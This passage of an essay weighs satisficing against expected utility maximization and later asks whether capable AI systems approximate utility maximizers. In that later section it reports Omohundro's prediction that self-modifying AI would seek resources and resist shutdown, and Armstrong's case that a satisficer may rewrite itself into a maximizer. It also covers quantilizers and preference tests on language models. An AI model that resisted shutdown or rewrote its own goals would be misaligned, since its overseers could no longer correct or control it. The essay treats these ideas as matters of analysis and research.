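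A lead of three percentage points is modest, and ordinary regression is not the strongest competitor. Artinger and colleagues report that simple rules have also outperformed more sophisticated methods. One rule predicts future events, such as a customer's next purchase, only from how recently the last one happened. In 60 data sets, it did better than random forests, a machine-learning method that had far more information. These comparisons, however, test estimates of facts. An expected utility maximizer would want such estimates, but none of the losing methods chooses between options by their expected utility.

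### Dividing money equally

A study of investment comes closer to a test of optimization itself. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets to get the best balance between expected return and risk. His method requires the expected return and variance of each asset and the covariance of each pair. For 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 350 numbers from past prices. The simplest alternative is to put the same amount into each asset, which requires no estimates.

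DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared optimizing models with equal division in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). In their 2006 draft, *1/N*, they reported that none of the 14 models they tried on seven sets of monthly returns did consistently better. They also calculated how much data Markowitz's method would need before an investor could expect it to do better than equal division. With figures typical of the American stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, while investors usually work with five or ten years of data.

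Suppose an investor is choosing between two assets that each have an expected return of 8 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, and that move almost exactly together. She should hold equal amounts. If she misjudges the first asset's expected return as 9 percent, however, then under the optimal formula she would put 635 percent of her money into the first asset and bet 535 percent against the second. Her true expected return would still be 8 percent, but her volatility would rise to about 26 percent. Optimizing as if estimates were exact means taking large risks to exploit differences that may not exist.

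The researchers used equal division as a benchmark and did not recommend it. They expect optimization to do better when there are few assets, plenty of data, and a large gap between the best portfolio and the equal one. Equal division is also not satisficing, because it involves neither search nor an aspiration level. One of their measures was the certainty-equivalent return, the risk-free return that an investor would value as highly as the portfolio. This is an expected utility measure, so equal division did well by the standard that the optimizing methods were designed to maximize. That result supports the earlier distinction between a criterion and a procedure.

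### Why ignoring information can help

Imagine fitting a method of prediction to many different samples of the same size. Its average squared error on new cases has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the method's average prediction and the true average. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

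For example, suppose an estate agent predicts what houses on a certain street will sell for. The true average is $15,600, and individual prices vary around it with a standard deviation of $2,000. She could ignore the street and always predict $15,000, which is the average for the town. Or she could average the last four sales on the street. In thousands of dollars, the errors are:

- Always $15,000: 0.6² + 0 + 2² = 4.36
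- Average of four sales: 0 + 2²/4 + 2² = 5.00

The fixed prediction is wrong on average, but the average of four sales is usually further off because the sample is so small. With twenty sales, the variance falls to 0.20 and the total to 4.20, so the street average is more accurate. The two are equally accurate at twelve sales.

Under risk, the agent knows the true average, so there is no variance to reduce and any bias only does harm. Simple rules can gain an advantage only when the agent must estimate something from limited data. In 63 data sets, Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) found that simple rules did well with little data and lost their advantage as the samples grew.

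Take-the-best can also have very little bias. Suppose the true weights of four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so the later cues can't outweigh the first cue that differs between the options. Take-the-best then gives the same answers as the correct weighted sum, without estimating the weights. Real weights seldom fit this pattern, but Şimşek (2013) found that in half of 51 data sets the two kinds of rule agreed on 90 percent of comparisons.

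### Is it ever best to discard information?

The estate agent could also have compromised between the town average and the street's recent sales. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) argue that such a compromise nearly always beats a rule that ignores information.

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing the data, and revises it as data come in. Suppose street averages across the town have a mean of $15,000 and a standard deviation of $600. With four sales from a street, the best estimate of its average lies 26 percent of the way from $15,000 to the average of those sales. Over many such streets, the squared error of this estimate, apart from noise, averages 0.26, compared with 0.36 for the fixed prediction and 1.00 for the plain average. An agent certain in advance that every street averaged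 exactly $15,000 would ignore the sales and make the fixed prediction.

Parpart and colleagues proved similar results for rules that Gigerenzer's group had studied. One of their models takes the direction of each cue as given, and its prior pulls the weights towards zero. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink but become more equal, until in the limit the model counts the cues in favour of each option. In a second model, the prior suppresses information about how the cues overlap, and with a suitable decision rule the model becomes take-the-best in the limit. With very weak priors, both models behave much like ordinary regression. In all 20 data sets from 1999, the models predicted best with priors of intermediate strength.

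This undermines the claim that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. But the compromise depends on a reasonable prior. An estate agent who thought the spread between streets was $2,000 would give the four sales a weight of 80 percent, and her error would be 0.65, well above the fixed rule's. Parpart and colleagues found the best strengths by comparing results on the test cases, but a real learner has to choose one beforehand. Artinger and colleagues add that nobody can calculate the ideal balance between bias and variance without knowing the process that generates the data.

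Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate models may be too hard for a brain to compute, in which case people might use simple rules as efficient approximations. That would bring back the trade-off between accuracy and effort that Gigerenzer wanted to avoid. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love later used take-the-best and cue-counting as starting points for regression in *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2022), so that the data could correct the rules. Gigerenzer's evidence still supports a weaker claim, that a simple rule can beat a more elaborate method that handles scarce data badly, as many standard methods do.

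### Choosing the right rule

If a rule is rational only in a suitable environment, the agent needs some way to tell which environment it is in. Take-the-best works well when a few cues dominate, but the agent must already know a good deal about the cues to know that this is the case. Choosing a rule is also a decision, so the regress from the previous section may arise here too.

Gigerenzer answers that people learn which rules work, much as they learn other skills. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car sales in which nearly all the dealers set a high price and then cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Dealers waited less time before each cut in densely populated areas with many competitors, which makes sense because failure to sell a car there shows sooner that the price is too high. They did not have to calculate the optimal interval. More elaborate methods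 also need a suitable environment. Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, points out that no method of learning from experience is reliable in every possible world.

But trial and error requires feedback, and some decisions provide very little. Artinger and colleagues praise the historian Allan Lichtman's rule for predicting American presidential elections. The rule has thirteen yes-or-no questions and predicts that the governing party will lose if six or more answers go against it. They credit it with ten correct predictions in a row, from 1984 to 2020, but in 2024 Lichtman used it to predict that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost. Ten elections are too few to distinguish a good rule from a lucky one, especially when people have proposed many rules and remember the successful ones. Artinger and colleagues also admit that few models of satisficing under uncertainty specify how people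 set and adjust their aspiration levels, which is the part of the theory that matters most for Simon.

### When good enough is as hard as best

Simon offered satisficing as a way to cope with problems too large to solve, but a threshold does not always make a problem easier. Suppose a delivery firm wants a route through all its stops that is shorter than k kilometres. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete. A proposed route is easy to check, but a fast method for deciding every such case would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

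A fast satisficer could be turned into an optimizer. If the shortest route is a whole number of kilometres between 1 and 1,024, asking whether there is a route of 512 kilometres or less halves the range of possible lengths. Halving the remaining range in the same way gives the exact length after ten answers. If satisficing were easy at every threshold, finding that length would be easy too. Shopping can be difficult for the same reason. Tshuva (2018), in *The Complexity of Choice and Loss Aversion*, shows that finding an affordable bundle of goods worth more than a given amount is NP-complete.

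Simon's best reply is that his agent can lower its aspiration level when no option meets it. For 50 stops there are more than 10⁶² routes, yet a driver who always goes to the nearest unvisited stop can plan a round trip by checking 1,225 distances. That route may be poor. But if going directly between two stops is never longer than going through a third, a method published by Nicos Christofides in 1976 always finds a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest. A modest target can therefore be far easier to reach than the optimum. This helps only if the agent is free to accept a modest target, and a firm whose drivers must finish within a legal limit on working hours may not be.

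## Whether capable AI systems approximate expected utility maximizers

Simon's evidence came mostly from people, who think slowly and have little time. Machines can be much faster, and some AI researchers expect the most capable ones to behave like expected utility maximizers whatever their designers intended. These researchers argue from the conditions von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on preferences. If an agent violates them, someone can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The researchers conclude that capable agents will avoid such losses, and so will satisfy the conditions and choose as if maximizing expected utility.

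### Paying to go in a circle

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives an example of a money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A new academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also offers B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because a step up in rank matters more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the difference in rank. The dean charges $20 for each exchange. The academic pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the exchanges.

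She can protect herself by thinking ahead. If she knows that three offers are coming, she can see that accepting B would lead her back to A with less money, so she stops at C. Gustafsson therefore has the dean change the order of the offers. The dean first offers to settle on A for $20. If she refuses, he will offer B for free, and if she refuses that too, C for free. She knows that she would accept the last offer, so she would take B to avoid ending up with C. But she would rather pay $20 and keep A than end up with B, so she pays. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept A for free.

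An agent with circular preferences can be led through a series of trades that only lose it money, but the argument from exploitation needs a similar trap for every condition of expected utility theory. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that nobody has found one for continuity. Suppose an agent ranks satisfactory outcomes but refuses any risk of an unsatisfactory one, much as a strict reading of Simon's 1955 rule requires. It will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, and another penny to remove a smaller one. These payments may be extravagant, but they are not a pure loss, because each one buys the agent a lower risk.

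Completeness is more disputed. Gustafsson defends it with a money-pump argument, and Bales suspects that this defence works for machines. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) rejects the claim that theorems rule out every alternative to expected utility maximization. Simon's job-hunter, who has no exchange rate between salary and climate, has incomplete preferences. Someone might move her from a well-paid job in a bad climate to a poorly paid one in a good climate, and then back to the original job at slightly lower pay. She has no objection to either move on its own. But she can avoid the loss if she remembers the jobs she has given up and refuses any job that is worse than one of them. She does not need a single scale of value to do this.

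### Why a machine might remove its own inconsistencies

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the argument to AI in a 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). He argued that markets and evolution punish only the inconsistencies that competitors have already found, whereas an AI that can rewrite its own program would look for weaknesses before anyone exploited them and try to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He predicted that such a system would also try to acquire resources and resist being switched off, since even a chess robot can play more games if it keeps running.

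Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described how inconsistent choices can cause losses even when no one exploits them. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he imagines a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people with the same money. Once he has made every such improvement, he behaves roughly as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he never thinks of one.

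These arguments give a capable agent a reason to become more consistent, but they do not show that it will become fully consistent. *AI prediction case study 5* similarly finds strong evidence that an AI could develop the drives Omohundro described, but concludes that further assumptions are needed to show that it very likely would.

### The limits of men and computers

Omohundro's proviso about expense leaves room for Simon's objection, which concerned the limits of computers as well as people. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that decision theory had seldom produced usable advice, given "the limited computational powers of men and computers".

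A machine can easily avoid circular preferences among final outcomes by scoring each one with a fixed formula and always preferring the higher score. But to choose actions, it must work out which outcomes they lead to. A hundred yes-or-no decisions make about 10³⁰ possible plans, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to check them all. If it checks only some, it may choose a plan that scores lower by its own formula than one it skipped. A machine that only behaves as if it maximizes expected utility does not avoid this problem. Bales describes an argument that an agent whose choices always matched expected utility maximization would somehow have solved the same intractable problem.

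A capable AI system may not need to find the exact optimum. Suppose Yudkowsky's administrator has 300 projects to choose from, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. He could fund them in order of lives saved per dollar, starting with the highest, until he reaches one he can't afford. If no project costs more than 1 percent of the budget, this method saves at least 99 percent of the lives that the best combination would. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but the remaining errors may be small.

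Bales doubts that removing inconsistencies from an agent's preferences would be worth the effort. An inconsistency that nobody exploits may do no harm, and a swindler can use fraud or threats against a perfectly consistent agent. Effort spent on consistency might do more good elsewhere, for example in understanding the stock market. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

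An agent with circular preferences may have a reason not to correct them in its successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it might pay to swap C for A, which its predecessor would consider a waste. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation probably pushes AI only part of the way towards expected utility maximization. He expects the push to be stronger in situations the AI is likely to meet, and strongest where exploitation is a serious risk.

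### What happened in chess

Simon also said in his Nobel lecture that the recommendations of decision theory would change as computers became more powerful. Chess, his example of a problem too large to solve, shows how much they can change. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined around 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, a tiny fraction of the 10²⁴ variations Simon estimated. Today's engines beat every human player, although nobody has solved the game.

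Deep Blue looked a limited number of moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and chose the move with the best score against the opponent's best replies. Some later engines instead estimate the expected result, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, which is very close to the expected utility rule. Both kinds of engine maximize over a simplified version of the game. Simon counted this as a form of satisficing. He said that decision makers can look for either the best solution to a simplified problem or a good-enough solution to a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. A chess engine can therefore be called either a satisficer in Simon's sense or an approximate maximizer, though it maximizes far more than Simon's 1955 procedure, which took the first good move it found.

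A human opponent gains little from the engine's remaining mistakes because she can't find them. Yudkowsky expects the same of powerful AI in general. He writes that if such an AI goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, we won't notice with "our tiny human brains". This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a weaker player can exploit a mistake that another program has found. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by using a weakness discovered this way.

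More capable systems will also face more capable rivals and take on larger problems. Bales notes that a more intelligent agent may draw finer distinctions between outcomes, which gives it more preferences to keep consistent. Chess is also an easy test for maximizers in one respect, because the rules are fixed and every possible result is known. More computing power helps less when an agent doesn't know what might happen.

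"Approximating an expected utility maximizer" can therefore mean at least three things:

- **Near-optimal results:** the agent gets almost as much expected utility as a maximizer would.
- **Similar choices:** the agent usually picks the same options as a maximizer.
- **Internal calculation:** the agent estimates probabilities and utilities and combines them to choose.

An agent can resemble an expected utility maximizer in just one respect: its results, its choices or its internal calculations. The house seller who held out for $15,000 earned nearly as much as the optimizer, but would have answered about a fifth of first-day offers differently. A chess program can play any position with seven or fewer pieces perfectly by looking up the best move in a table, without calculating anything during the game. The money-pump argument concerns choices and the losses they cause, so it is weak evidence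 about a machine's internal calculations.

### Would a satisficing machine stay one?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that building satisficers to avoid the possible dangers of maximizers is less safe than it sounds. Suppose a machine is programmed to obtain paperclips and accepts any plan with an expected yield of at least nine. If it can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximizer is an easy way to reach that target, because a maximizer in its position should have an expected yield at least as high as its own.

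A reader of Armstrong's post supplied an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down for ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would take the ten and expect 9, which meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

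Sally could also plan in advance to refuse the nine, though she would then already be acting like a maximizer. The example depends on how she values the tenth paperclip. If it is worth nothing to her, she expects a value of 8.5 either way and has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that this version of Sally is a maximizer too, with a utility function that stops rising at nine.

His argument mainly shows that a satisficer has no general reason to avoid becoming a maximizer. A satisficer will accept any plan that meets its target, and that may include building or becoming a maximizer. Which plan it adopts depends on the order in which it considers them.

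Armstrong's machine has a low target because someone chose it, whereas Simon's agents stop early because their capacity to search is limited, and that limit loosens as computers get faster. Simon also expected aspiration levels to rise when good options become easy to find, so a machine built on his model would tend to set higher targets as it became more capable. His theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a powerful AI will stop at modest results, and a designer who wants this has to build it in.

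Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed a design called a quantilizer. It starts with a distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.

Suppose a bank lists 1,000 trading plans that its human traders are equally likely to follow. One of them would make the most money but crash the market. A profit maximizer is certain to choose that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the best 100 plans, so it has a 1 percent chance of causing a crash, ten times the human rate. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that the expected cost of relying on such a quantilizer is never more than ten times that of drawing from the base distribution γ. Her design also addresses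 Armstrong's worry, provided that building a maximizer is very unlikely under γ.

The protection weakens with repetition. If the bank's quantilizer draws a new plan on each of 250 trading days, it has a 92 percent chance of causing at least one crash, compared with 22 percent for the human traders. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of γ. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* adds that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than its base distribution only by becoming more dangerous, and that it requires a lot of computation. A quantilizer still has to rank actions by expected utility, so it doesn't avoid the calculation that Simon thought too demanding.

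### Tests on language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the preferences of large language models fit a utility function. The researchers showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required each model to answer A or B to indicate which it would prefer. They swapped the order of the options and repeated the questions, since a model may not give the same answer every time.

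They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and modelled the probability that a model prefers x to y as

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the gap in average utility, the more reliably the model should choose the better outcome. This formula fitted more capable models better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a circle, whereas answering at random would produce 25 percent.

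An expected utility maximizer must rank outcomes consistently and also choose the lottery with the highest expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues therefore compared the utility a model assigned to a lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. The gap was smaller in larger models. In questions with free-form answers, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which is some evidence that the models represent utilities internally, but does not show that they calculate with these representations when they choose.

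However, they also found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, discounted future money hyperbolically, as people often do. Someone who does this may prefer $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, yet prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. A year later, she would rather take the $1,000, and may pay to undo her earlier choice. Larger models fitted the hyperbolic pattern better, so they did not become more consistent in every respect.

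Later tests also found orderly rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven newer models, which predicted 94.4 percent of the choices that the researchers had held back. But it also found a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave every model it tested a transitivity score between 0.957 and 1. The models did worst on the requirement that adding a third option should not change how they compare the first two. The largest violations came from models such as Google's Gemma 4 that were strongly biased by the labels or positions of the answers.

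A model can give inconsistent answers without having inconsistent preferences. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that a model assigns a probability to each option, and that some variation in its choices is compatible with rationality. Mazeika and colleagues use a formula that treats this variation as random noise around a single ranking. If that were right, a model that usually chose x over y and y over z would also usually choose x over z.

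*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports patterns that such noise could not explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. A model that switches between several rankings can produce these patterns. If it used Alice's, Bob's and Carol's rankings a third of the time each, it would prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each with probability two-thirds. Like the company board, it would have circular preferences even though each ranking it used was consistent.

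Questions about how much someone values things are more demanding than questions about which they prefer. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, she should be willing to add $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' judgments did not fit any single utility function well. The models were judging someone else's preferences, but AI agents may use such judgments to choose on a person's behalf.

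Developers also train models with rewards, which makes behaviour that scored well more likely. This can produce an agent that seeks reward, but such an agent need not maximize expected utility. It may search briefly and take the first plan that seems likely to get enough reward. Training may also instil habits that worked on past tasks without giving the agent a consistent way to compare gambles on new ones. Training is more like a designer searching for a good program than an agent calculating what to do, and it may not find the best program the machine could run.

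Choices between two options on a screen are also a poor test of satisficing, because the model doesn't have to search for options or decide when to stop. A version of Caplin, Dean and Martin's search experiment for AI would let a model look for its own options, penalize it for time spent thinking, and track the best option found so far. Researchers could then see whether its stopping point changed with the penalty and the benefits of further search, as an optimizer's should.
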